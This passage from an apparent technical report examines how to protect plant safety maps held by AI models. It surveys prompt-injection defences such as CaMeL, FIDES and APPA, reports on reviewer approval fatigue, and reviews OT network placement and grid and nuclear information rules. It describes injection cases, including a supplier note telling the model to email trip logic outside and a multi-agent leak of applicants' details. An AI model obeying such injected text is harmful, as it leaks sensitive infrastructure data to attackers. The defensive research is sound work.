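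A plant assistant with one compartment for mechanical work and another for instruments could separate the facts in these permits just as effectively. It would also refuse an operator who asked for them, whereas nobody had made the permits secret. Two connected platforms also fed the fire, because they kept pumping oil for about an hour after the first explosion and some of it flowed back.

Researchers have not yet measured how much an assistant's diagnoses suffer when it can see only part of a plant. Fu and Gabriel's abandoned printout method gives some indication, because it lost connections at page breaks, as it would at compartment boundaries. Later stages of the software didn't check for this, so every trace and explanation inherited the errors. But the method also added false connections, so its results don't isolate the effect of the missing ones. A site could test this directly by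 hiding one controller's part of the graph and asking the assistant the same questions again.

An assistant should at least warn the user when a trace stops at a compartment boundary, as Fu and Gabriel's software does when a size limit cuts a result short. The warning reveals that something lies beyond the boundary, a kind of clue that Ashby and colleagues say people use to make inferences. But for staff responsible for the equipment, an incomplete answer that looks complete is probably more dangerous than revealing that clue.

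Piper Alpha also suggests dividing the knowledge by unit, so that operators can see every safeguard on the equipment they run, including work by other trades, and a breach exposes only one unit. Dividing by protection layer would hide shared sensors from an attacker more effectively, but it would also hide them from the operators. A few safety engineers would still need to see across units, and their accounts would need the strongest protection.

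### Emergency access

In some emergencies, operators will need records from outside their compartment. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to refuse access by default, because people soon notice a mistaken refusal and report it. During an emergency, however, operators may notice it too late. They should therefore have their own unit's trip list and emergency procedures at all times, so that they need an exception only in unusual cases.

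For those cases, Saltzer and Schroeder's "prescript" is useful. It is a rule someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the need is real. An operator might name the unit and the alarm, and the software would open that unit's records until the end of the shift. Requiring a second person's approval would make abuse harder, but it is suitable only where waiting for that approval is safe.

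An insider, or a thief with an operator's account, could invent an emergency. Checking for a real alarm would stop the crudest attempts, although a large plant may have some alarm active at almost any time. Recording each use helps to detect abuse afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder considered relying on such records instead of prevention, and gave the example of a military plan that its owners can replace once they know it has leaked. A plant can't replace its trip settings as easily. They also warned that a clever attacker may erase the evidence, so a plant should keep the log where the assistant's users can't change it.

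The log is also useful after a real emergency. Brewer and Nash wrote that when management needs an analyst to take over a sick colleague's files, what should happen depends on what that analyst has already read. In an emergency, a plant would usually have to grant an operator access anyway. But when later deciding what else to open to the operator, it could treat them as having read both compartments, since they will still know what they read after the records are closed.

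Exceptions can also become permanent. Piper Alpha's crew switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that they wouldn't be sucked into an intake. Diving was so common that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time, and on the night of the disaster smoke and flames kept anyone from reaching them. Emergency access to a safety map should expire automatically. If operators need it every week, the site has probably drawn their ordinary compartments too narrowly.

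## Designs that restrict where information can flow

A safety engineer needs to open much of a site's safety map for her work, so compartments don't greatly reduce what an attacker could take through an injection into her session. Another group of designs, built on the assumption that some injections will succeed, aims to keep the assistant from passing protected data to the attacker even when they do.

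### A dangerous combination

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the two Copilot flaws, both involved this combination. Willison notes that vendors usually fix such leaks by closing the outward channel. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because in web security that rate is "very much a failing grade".

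Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a similar idea into a design rule. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties has to work under supervision, such as having a person approve its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's outward channel because it covers opening a valve as well as sending an email.

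A plant assistant can't do its job without private data, so it has to give up one of the other two properties. Fu and Gabriel's assistant mostly does without both, since it works from the plant's own control logic and can only read. A maintenance team may want an assistant that also reads notes from equipment suppliers and files tickets that suppliers can see, which would give it all three. Meta lets an agent switch which properties it has during a session, for instance by reading the web first and then losing its outside connection before it opens private records. That would be little help with a repair, because the plant and the supplier write back and forth.

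### Six simpler patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that tightly limit agents handling untrusted text. The guiding principle is that once an agent has read such text, the text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
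| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change the content those actions pass on |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Make the answer for that document wrong |
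| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Change what the second model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and text-reading models | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Affect the first step, if it was in the prompt, but not the reply |

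Fu and Gabriel's assistant is close to an action selector, because its model only helps choose among eight types of query, but it isn't a pure one, because the model then reads the results to explain them.

All six patterns give up some flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees.

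### How CaMeL handles a request

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which follows the code-then-execute pattern and adds a check on where each piece of data may go. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. They would work as follows if an engineer asked why a compressor had tripped, and the answer was partly in the plant's protection logic and partly in a note from the compressor's supplier.

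1. A planning model sees the engineer's question and a description of the available tools, but no plant records. It writes a short program that traces the trip signal, fetches the supplier's note, asks for an explanation based on both, and shows it to the engineer.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the logic and the note as variables, and the planning model never sees what they contain.
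3. A second model, which has no tools, reads both variables and writes the explanation. The interpreter stores that as a variable too.
4. The interpreter records where each variable came from and who may read it. A new variable inherits these records from the variables that went into it.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small piece of code that looks at the call and the records and either allows or denies it.

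If the supplier's note contains a hidden instruction to email the trip logic to an outside address, the second model might try to obey it. But the program has no step that sends anything, and nothing in the note can add one, so the note can only spoil the explanation.

The risk is greater if the engineer also asks for a reply to the supplier. The program then has a legitimate sending step, and the second model could put the trip logic into the reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an email assistant with this weakness. With two separate models but no labels, an injection makes the second model quote private notes in a reply, which the program sends. Adding labels blocks any such reply, however the second model behaves. Separating the models protects the plan, but protecting the data also requires the last two steps.

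### Labels on the compressor answer

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a design from Microsoft in which labels do more of the work. A label (R, t) consists of R, the set of people who may read the data, and t, which marks its source as trusted or untrusted. When software combines two items, the result gets the label

(R₁ ∩ R₂, the lower of t₁ and t₂)

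Only people who may read both inputs may read the result, and one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. For the compressor, this gives:

| Item | Who may read it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Protection logic | Engineer, safety engineer | Trusted |
| Supplier's note | Engineer, safety engineer, supplier | Untrusted |
| Explanation of the trip | Engineer, safety engineer | Untrusted |

FIDES can apply two rules before a tool call. Under the trust rule, an action with consequences may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced it. Under the reader rule, information may enter a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is permitted to read the information.

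The engineer may see the explanation on her screen because she is one of its permitted readers. Its untrusted label doesn't prevent this, since FIDES does not treat a reply to the user as an action with consequences. But the chat window must only display the text and fetch nothing from outside, including pictures. The engineer should also be able to see that the explanation draws on an outside note, which could have made it wrong. Showing the traced logic next to the explanation, as Fu and Gabriel do, lets her compare the two.

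A ticket to the supplier breaks the reader rule, because the supplier is not allowed to read the protection logic or, therefore, anything derived from it. An internal ticket that the supplier can open later also breaks the rule.

Whether the software stops the ticket depends on how the site combines the two rules. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, let a message go out if it satisfies either rule. This is sensible for much office work, since a user who plainly asked for a message presumably meant to send it. But if the engineer says "explain the trip and tell the supplier", the decision to send comes entirely from her trusted request. If the trust rule covers only that decision and the choice of recipient, the ticket can leave with the trip settings in it, even though she didn't know the explanation would contain them. A plant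 should therefore make the reader rule compulsory for this tool.

Someone authorized to release plant information must then review the ticket. They might delete the settings and approve a shorter text, such as a request to check one valve. In APPA, a later system, an approval covers one exact call and leaves every label unchanged, so the next ticket needs its own approval. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof of this. The assistant could also avoid the problem by writing the ticket from the engineer's words and the supplier's note, without reading the protection logic. The supplier is allowed to read both sources, so no release is necessary.

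### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The task figures are simple averages over the four settings, from runs without attacks.

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 0 | 42% |
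| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

Hiding untrusted text from the planner prevented most of the attacks, and the policy checks prevented the rest. FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent with policy checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

The zeros come from the researchers' own review of the results. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks. Across all the agents, the researchers discounted cases that included attempts the policy had blocked and attacks that changed only the wording of a text, which could still mislead an operator.

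CaMeL has similar drawbacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is significantly slower than lighter defences, partly because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the results closest to plant work. The researchers used AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates to four specialists. One task is to identify which of a chiller's sensors could be relevant to an overheating compressor. Putting CaMeL around each agent reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The loss therefore seems to shrink as models improve.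 But the researchers ran CaMeL without any data policies, so completion would probably fall further at a plant that also checked who was allowed to read the data.

Most of the failures happened because the program was fixed before anyone had seen the data. A fixed program suits a trip investigation badly because what an engineer checks next often depends on what she has just found. In some runs, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the program continued. An engineer could then get a confident explanation based on data from the wrong compressor. A program that checked the machine's name and the time range against the request before continuing would catch the simplest of these errors.

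For the newest models, zero successful attacks on a benchmark is weaker evidence of security than it used to be. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' security test, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large competition. A better argument for these designs is that their protection doesn't depend on a model noticing the attack. This should most help sites running a small local model, but such a model may also be the worst at writing the programs.

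### What the 2026 successors improved

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its protection can fail when agents work together. One agent may correctly treat a database entry as untrusted, then include it in a message to a second agent, which treats the whole message as a trusted instruction. In their demonstration, an injection in a database of job applicants made a notification agent email the applicants' details to an outsider, even though CaMeL protected every agent. A site with an assistant for each unit and a coordinator that consults them could have the same weakness.

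The multi-CaMeL defense gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and keeps everything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL around each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

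CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, does some of the checking before the program runs. CaMeL checks each tool call when the call is made, so a request can run through a long analysis and fail at the last step. CaMeLoT converts the program into a map of every path it could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. At a plant, the rule might be that no ticket goes to a supplier until someone has approved its release. If the search finds a violation, the planning model receives the offending path and tries to repair the program. CaMeLoT treats loops cautiously and can reject some safe programs. It also relies on CaMeL for checks that depend on actual data, such as who may read a particular record.

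Another extension, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), adapts the design to agents that work through a computer screen. One model plans all the branches in advance and another reads the screenshots.

Garby and colleagues focused more on whether the tracking itself is correct. They found that CaMeL could leave a value marked public even though a secret had helped determine it, and that its tracking didn't cover the code for retrying failed programs. They built a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and gave a computer-checked proof that its software enforces the labels. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. Those two successes don't contradict the proof, because software can enforce a policy correctly while the policy still allows some attacks.

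### When labels spread too far

Every record an assistant reads can make the label on its answer stricter, and none can make it looser. Imagine a site with 40 staff where a random 90% may read any given record. On average, the number who may read an answer based on n records is

40 × 0.9ⁿ

That is 36 people for one record, 14 for ten and fewer than two for thirty. Real permissions follow people's roles and overlap much more, so the number of permitted readers would fall more slowly. But the software can't determine which records the model used, so it has to count them all. An answer that needed only three of forty retrieved records has the restrictions of all forty, and one note from a supplier among them makes the answer untrusted.

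Retrieving fewer records helps. Costa and colleagues also point to research on estimating which inputs influenced an answer and then regenerating the answer from only those inputs.

Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once the software has refused a release because of a label, the assistant can't fix the problem by reading more. APPA therefore suggests alternatives, such as asking for approval. APPA can also open a temporary branch of the conversation that reads the restricted material and returns only an answer in a preset form, such as a number within a range or one item from a list. For example, a branch could read the compressor's protection logic and return one of a dozen fault categories for the ticket, while the logic itself stays out of the main conversation.

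A fixed form limits how much information can get out, but hostile text in the supplier's note could still make the branch pick the wrong category, and even a correct category reveals something to the supplier about why the machine tripped. Someone at the plant has to decide in advance that the categories are safe to release.

In Kravchenko and colleagues' tests, no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs, and APPA completed between 64% and 91% of tasks, depending on the model and the test. One model completed 88% of a set of corporate tasks with the full system, 56.5% without branches and 35% without the suggested ways forward. This is good evidence that an assistant needs a way to recover from a refusal. APPA also beat FIDES in most of the comparisons, but the researchers wrote the FIDES policies themselves, which lacked several rules that the corporate tasks depended on.

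### Tired reviewers

All of these systems send some decisions to a person. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES, to send fewer. It gives the planning model the rules that apply to each tool, so the model can look for a plan that needs no approval. With o4-mini, approvals fell from an average of 36.8 to 19.2 per run of the AgentDojo benchmark, and completion fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%. With o3-mini, Prudentia finished 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every action with consequences.

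Users have fewer actions to approve partly because they can vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can mark the email as trusted once instead of approving ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately offer no such shortcut for secrecy, because whether private information may be sent out depends heavily on the situation. Each ticket to the compressor's supplier would still need its own decision.

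They report no successful attacks on AgentDojo, but this result assumes that a person would stop any harmful action that came up for approval. That is doubtful because people can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

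In a more direct test, summarised in a blog post by Hyrax, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the plans they see, which suggests that people read a plan more carefully than a series of small requests.

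A plant could therefore ask reviewers for few approvals and, for each one, show them the whole ticket, its recipient and the restricted passages. It could also occasionally add a test ticket containing an invented trip setting to see whether reviewers notice. A classifier might screen tickets first, but one that recognises dangerous commands won't necessarily recognise a sensitive setting.

### Wrong policies and authorised readers

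The interpreter enforces whatever labels and policies the site gives it. If someone marks the protection logic as readable by suppliers, the ticket will pass every check and go out. Labels for a plant's records would have the same kinds of errors as the permissions used to filter records before retrieval. Each new tool also needs a policy written by somebody who knows where its output goes.

Even correct labels can miss indirect clues. Suppose the assistant opens a ticket with a valve supplier only when that supplier's valve is part of the trip's logic. The supplier would learn even from a blank ticket that the valve can trip the compressor. FIDES deliberately doesn't prevent this kind of leak, because Costa and colleagues judged that preventing it would block too much useful work. Garby and colleagues' language does track such clues, except for what someone can infer from whether a program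 finishes.

FIDES and CaMeL also treat the user as trustworthy. They defend against hostile text in documents, so if a contractor tries to talk the assistant into revealing a trip list, the limits on what his account can retrieve have to stop him.

An engineer who is allowed to read the explanation can copy it into a new message and ask the assistant to send it to the supplier. FIDES normally labels anything a user types as trusted and public, so the copied trip settings would lose their restrictions. A site can label typed messages as internal instead, which would catch an engineer who pasted the text without thinking, but not one who read the settings to the supplier over the phone.

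## Network placement and the rules on sensitive plant information

A site can choose which networks its assistant's copy of the safety map is connected to. That choice affects who could reach the map without an engineer's help, but an engineer could still read trip settings to a supplier over the phone, whatever label the settings carry. Security agencies have published advice on network placement, and rules on sensitive plant information restrict the choice at some plants.

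### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other security agencies, including Australia's ACSC. The guidance is voluntary. Several companies contributed, including BP and Nozomi Networks, which sells its own AI assistant.

The agencies want operators to check first whether an established tool would do the job. If AI is still the best choice, they prefer a push-based design, in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no standing connection into the OT network. A server at the pressure vessel might send the latest readings to an AI system every minute, and an intruder who took over that system would have no open path back to the feed valve. The agencies also prefer that the plant send summaries or selected measurements rather than all its data. For data going to business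 networks, they recommend one-way transfer through a holding store that the site audits.

Pushing data out of the OT network protects the plant from the AI but does little to protect the data. Exporting a trip list, for example, creates a second copy where more people can reach it.

The agencies advise "not sharing sensitive data with AI models", especially models that outside parties host. They add that a foreign supplier's government may require it to act against the operator's interests. Taken literally, the advice against sharing would rule out every plant assistant, even one on the site's own server, because the agencies count logic diagrams and safety-related information among the data that most need protection. They present the advice as a way to reduce risk, so they probably don't mean it as a ban, but they don't say how much sharing is acceptable.

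The advice on contracts is more specific. A supplier should disclose which AI features its product contains and where the models run, and should tell customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice. The operator should be able to switch AI features off, and should ask whether the product works on site or without continuous internet access. A data usage policy should cover where data stays, how it is sent, encrypted and stored, and whether the supplier may train on it. A site with a safety map would also want the names of any companies the supplier passes prompts to, and a date for deleting indexes and logs. These terms help in a dispute, but the supplier may not notice a theft and so can't report it, as happened with the three providers in Dragos's canary study.

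The agencies advise that language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions, because the models are unreliable. That advice covers a decision such as whether to restart the vessel. An assistant that only explains the trip leaves that decision to the operator. A wrong explanation can still lead the operator to a wrong decision, so the agencies also want staff to check AI output against other sensors and keep their manual skills. None of this advice addresses secrecy, since even a model that never made a mistake could leak the trip list.

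The guidance leaves open whether one assistant should hold a whole safety map. Its worked example is a system that predicts generator failures from sensor readings and maintenance records, and such a system does not need interlock logic. A site that sent its data out to a language model on the business network, where the agencies expect most such models to be, could end up with its safety map there too.

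### Zones, conduits and data diodes

IEC 62443, the international series of standards for industrial cyber-security, offers a way to plan such placements. It divides a site into zones (groups of equipment with the same security needs) and conduits (the communication paths between zones). Zones differ from Purdue levels, which sort equipment by what it does, so two servers at level 3 can belong to different zones. The standard puts safety equipment in its own zone where possible. If the vessel's trip and its ordinary controller can't be separated, the whole zone containing them has to meet the safety system's requirements.

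The site gives each zone a target security level from 1, which covers casual or accidental misuse, to 4, which covers skilled attackers with extensive resources. It can set separate targets for different kinds of protection, including confidentiality and availability. The plant can run for a day without the assistant, so the assistant's server can have a lower availability target than the safety controller. But the server holds a copy of the controller's logic, so it needs a confidentiality target at least as high.

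A data diode is a conduit that can physically carry data in only one direction. It is usually an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so a stolen password can't make it carry data backwards. A firewall can impose the same rule in software, but someone can misconfigure or change it.

The direction of the diode determines what it protects. A diode that carries data out of the control network keeps commands from coming back in through it, while one that carries data into the assistant's network keeps the assistant from sending anything out by that path.

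The receiver also can't request missing data again. The export behind Fu and Gabriel's plant graph has 812,547 rows. If a transfer lost one row in 100,000, the new graph would lack about eight rows, any of which might link a sensor to a trip. The sender should therefore include a row count and a checksum (a short code computed from the file), so that the receiver can reject an incomplete export and someone can send it again.

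### Three places to run the model

A site can use a model hosted in the cloud, in a buffer zone between the plant and office networks, or on a server with no outside connection. In the table, the buffer zone receives plant data through a diode, and office staff can open the assistant. The cloud column is for a site that keeps its own document index and sends the provider only the records needed to answer each question.

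| | Cloud model | Buffer zone | Disconnected site server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider could reach | Records sent with questions, through a breach at the provider, and more with a stolen account | Everything pushed into the zone, after breaking in from the office network | Nothing over a network, but possibly backups and files that people carry out |
| What a supplier could reach | Every prompt and answer, if it runs the model | Whatever its maintenance account opens | Whatever its engineers can open or copy on a visit |
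| What an insider could reach | Records within their permissions, perhaps from home | The same records, from the office | The same records, on site |
| Choice of model | Any, including the strongest | Models the site can obtain and run | Models the site can obtain and run |
| Updates | Immediate, but the provider may choose the timing | Through a server that checks them first | By hand |

If the assistant runs in the cloud, one question about a trip sends a small part of the map to the provider, and a year of questions could send most of it. If the provider also hosts the index, it has the whole map from the first day.

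One-way transfer to the buffer zone can make the outside copy of plant data larger than it would be if the assistant could fetch only what it needed. Nothing can travel back through the diode, so the assistant can't query the plant's historian for one valve's position at the moment of a trip. The site has to copy the readings out in advance, and since nobody knows which valve will stick, it would have to copy nearly all of them. Summaries are enough for forecasting maintenance, as the agencies suggest, but seldom for investigating a trip.

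Fu and Gabriel's server, by contrast, keeps all data inside the plant but gives the assistant a standing, read-only connection to the alarm server and the historian, which the joint guidance advises against. A site could get most of the benefits of both designs by putting the assistant in its own zone, whose only connection is a diode from the control network. The site would still have to copy the historian, but the copy would stay inside the plant. Engineers would have to use the assistant at terminals in that zone, which is inconvenient for anyone who works in the office.

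How much quality a site loses by running its own model depends on the task. In Fu and Gabriel's design, ordinary software does the tracing and a small local model explains the result, so a stronger model might add little. A local model can also do better than a cloud model on harder work. When the two researchers had models read 100 pages of control diagrams, the large Qwen model they ran themselves got 75% of the logic equations exactly right, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 4%. Both were poor at finding connections, as only 41% of those Qwen reported and 24% of those Gemini reported were correct. The test used one prompt and one kind of document, and Google has since replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't show which company's models are better in general. The large Qwen model also ran on much more hardware than the assistant uses.

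An open-ended assistant that reads manuals and plans its own searches would probably lose more by running on a local model. It would also depend more on the model's resistance to prompt injection, which has improved quickly in the newest cloud models. A local model doesn't change until someone replaces it, so its weaknesses remain, but the site's test results also stay valid. With a cloud model, a provider's update can suddenly make those results obsolete.

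### The zero-trust guide of April 2026

Zero trust is a security approach in which no user or device gets access just for being on the right network. On 29 April 2026, CISA and four US departments and agencies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*. It has no section on AI, but several of its recommendations apply to an assistant's server.

The guide warns buyers against products that rely on an air gap for their security, because people can bridge the gap, usually with a USB stick or another removable drive. It recommends controlling who may use such drives, encrypting what they carry, checking digital signatures before opening files, and auditing their use. A disconnected assistant needs all of these controls, because every new model and software fix has to be brought in from outside. For security software, the guide suggests a server in the buffer zone that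 downloads updates and sends them into the plant, so that nothing in the plant contacts the supplier. A site with an assistant in the buffer zone could bring in model files the same way.

Another recommendation is to keep the office and plant login systems separate. If an assistant that office staff can open checks permissions against the office directory, an intruder with an office administrator's account could give themselves a safety engineer's rights and read the map without entering the OT network. The assistant should have its own accounts or use the plant's, although staff would then need another password.

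A site can't just keep less of this information. According to the guide, operators need cause-and-effect matrices, signal lists, logic printouts and specification sheets to restore damaged control systems, and CISA calls retaining such documents critical. Together, these documents contain much of what a safety map would. A site has to store them even if it never installs an assistant. If it does install one, it needs a copy that an attacker can't destroy along with the assistant's server.

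### What the information rules cover

Some plants have legal duties covering their documents as well as their networks. Most of these rules predate language models, so a site that builds an assistant has to work out whether they cover a compilation of individually harmless records, the assistant's index, and a model fine-tuned on protected material. None of the rules mentions indexes or models, so the entries for those two below are interpretations of the rules' general wording.

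| Rules | Compilation of harmless items | Index | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-011, for the North American grid | Covered if together they pose a threat | Covered if it contains protected information | Unclear |
| US nuclear safeguards information | Only certain documents | Covered if it contains protected information | Unclear |
| US critical energy infrastructure information | Possibly, if useful for planning an attack | Covered if it contains designated information | Unclear |
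| EU directives on network security and critical entities | No special status | No special status, but general security duties apply | The same as for an index |

#### Grid information

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards for the grid. One of them, CIP-011, requires operators to identify and protect information about the computer systems that run the grid. The standard applies only to systems with a high or medium impact on the grid, so it does not cover many smaller power plants.

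The definition in NERC's *CIP Definitions* (2024) handles compilations better than the other rules. It excludes single items that pose no threat alone, such as a device name or one network address without context, but includes "collections of network addresses" and the layout of the network. An asset inventory assembled for an assistant could therefore need protection even if none of its entries did, much as under the US government's rule on classification by compilation.

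The rules cover information that could help someone gain access to a grid computer system or threaten that system. A map of the network clearly qualifies. A turbine's trip setting might not, because it helps an intruder cause physical damage after getting in but does little to help him get in. An operator could reasonably decide that much of a safety map falls outside the rules, in which case protecting that part would be the operator's own choice.

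Protected information stays protected wherever it is stored, as a post on Energy Central, an industry site, points out. A protected network diagram copied into an assistant's index is therefore still protected. A model fine-tuned on protected information is harder to classify, because its weights contain no passage that an auditor could read, although the model may repeat one. Since operators choose their own methods for identifying protected information, they can resolve the uncertainty by listing the model as protected, along with the assistant's index and logs.

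A related standard, CIP-004, controls who gets access to the information. Its current version, as quoted by Energy Central, counts people as having access only if they can both "obtain and use" it. This helps with cloud storage, because a company that holds an encrypted file without the key can't use it. It helps less with a cloud model, which needs readable text. The operator would have to find out whether any of the provider's staff could see that text during processing.

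The wording also refers to individuals, and an AI agent isn't one. Another Energy Central post argues that the standards should never treat agents as vetted staff with full electronic access to grid systems, because nobody can definitively audit a language model. That argument is about agents controlling equipment. An agent that only reads protected records raises a narrower problem, because the people who see its answers may not have clearance for everything it read.

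In Order 919, FERC (2026), the US energy regulator, approved a new version of CIP-011 and a revised definition of protected information. They take effect in July 2028, about two years after the order, though operators may adopt them earlier. The changes are meant for virtual machines, which share one physical computer. Under NERC's 2024 draft definitions, a virtual machine that shares a processor or memory with a grid control system also needs protection. A plant that ran its assistant on spare capacity in a control server could therefore bring the assistant under more of the standards.

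NERC is also considering a separate "100-series" of standards for cloud and third-party services, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). Buchanan's July presentation, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (2026), lists AI among the emerging risks against which NERC is checking its existing standards. For now, the advice to operators is general. In *Grid Transformation*, written for the regional overseer Texas RE, Mejia tells them to reassess how they identify and protect information whenever they adopt new technology.

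#### Nuclear and energy information

US nuclear plants must protect safeguards information, which is unclassified but sensitive material about their security. The rule's list of this information, which FindLaw reproduces, begins with the site's "composite physical security plan" and detailed drawings of its security system. The list also includes lists of safety equipment that a security plan identifies as vital to protect, but it does not include ordinary trip logic.

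This leaves a gap that an assistant could widen. It might use operating procedures and control logic, neither of which is safeguards information, to work out which pumps and valves a plant can't do without. The resulting list could closely resemble a protected list of vital equipment, even though none of it came from a security plan. The rule names particular kinds of document and, unlike NERC's, has no general test for compilations.

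The rule has long required that material that does qualify be handled on a stand-alone computer, with no connection to any network that unauthorised people can use. That effectively rules out both an ordinary cloud model and a buffer zone that office staff can reach. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, so licensees should check the current text before relying on this requirement.

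In October 2024, the NRC issued a study of how its rules fit AI, which looked for gaps in the use of AI in nuclear applications. Based on that study, an official said in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) that the regulations were "fairly flexible enough", and that verifying whether people can explain a system's output would be harder. The flexible wording leaves each licensee to decide a separate question, whether an index of plant records is itself sensitive.

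FERC manages a separate category called critical energy infrastructure information, which covers specific engineering, vulnerability or design details about energy facilities that could help someone plan an attack. A shutdown diagram might well fit that description. But the category mainly protects documents that companies give to the government or that agencies produce, so a plant's own diagram isn't covered just because it's sensitive. People who receive protected documents from FERC normally sign a non-disclosure agreement, and a consultant could easily break it by loading the documents into an assistant with other users.

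#### Europe

The nearest European counterpart was a 2008 directive on critical infrastructure, which defined sensitive information as facts that someone could use to plan the disruption or destruction of an installation. A safety map would probably have met that definition. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive replaced the 2008 directive in October 2024. The new directive and NIS2, the EU's main cyber-security directive, limit how authorities exchange confidential information and require operators to manage their risks. NIS2 mentions access control, asset management and supplier security. An operator would have to secure an assistant under these duties, but neither directive creates a protected class of plant information comparable to NERC's. National secrecy laws may go further.

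In Europe, the Seveso III directive also requires large sites with dangerous chemicals to make their safety reports available to the public on request, with sensitive parts removed. An assistant that indexes both the full and public versions must track which one it is quoting.

The EU's AI Act regulates the assistant more than the information it holds. The Act classes AI as high-risk when used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already need safety approval to 2 August 2028. An assistant that only explains an automatic shutdown to an engineer probably isn't a safety component, while one whose output could stop a turbine might be. Where the duties apply, they include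 logging and resistance to attacks on confidentiality, but they don't limit how much of a safety map one assistant may hold.
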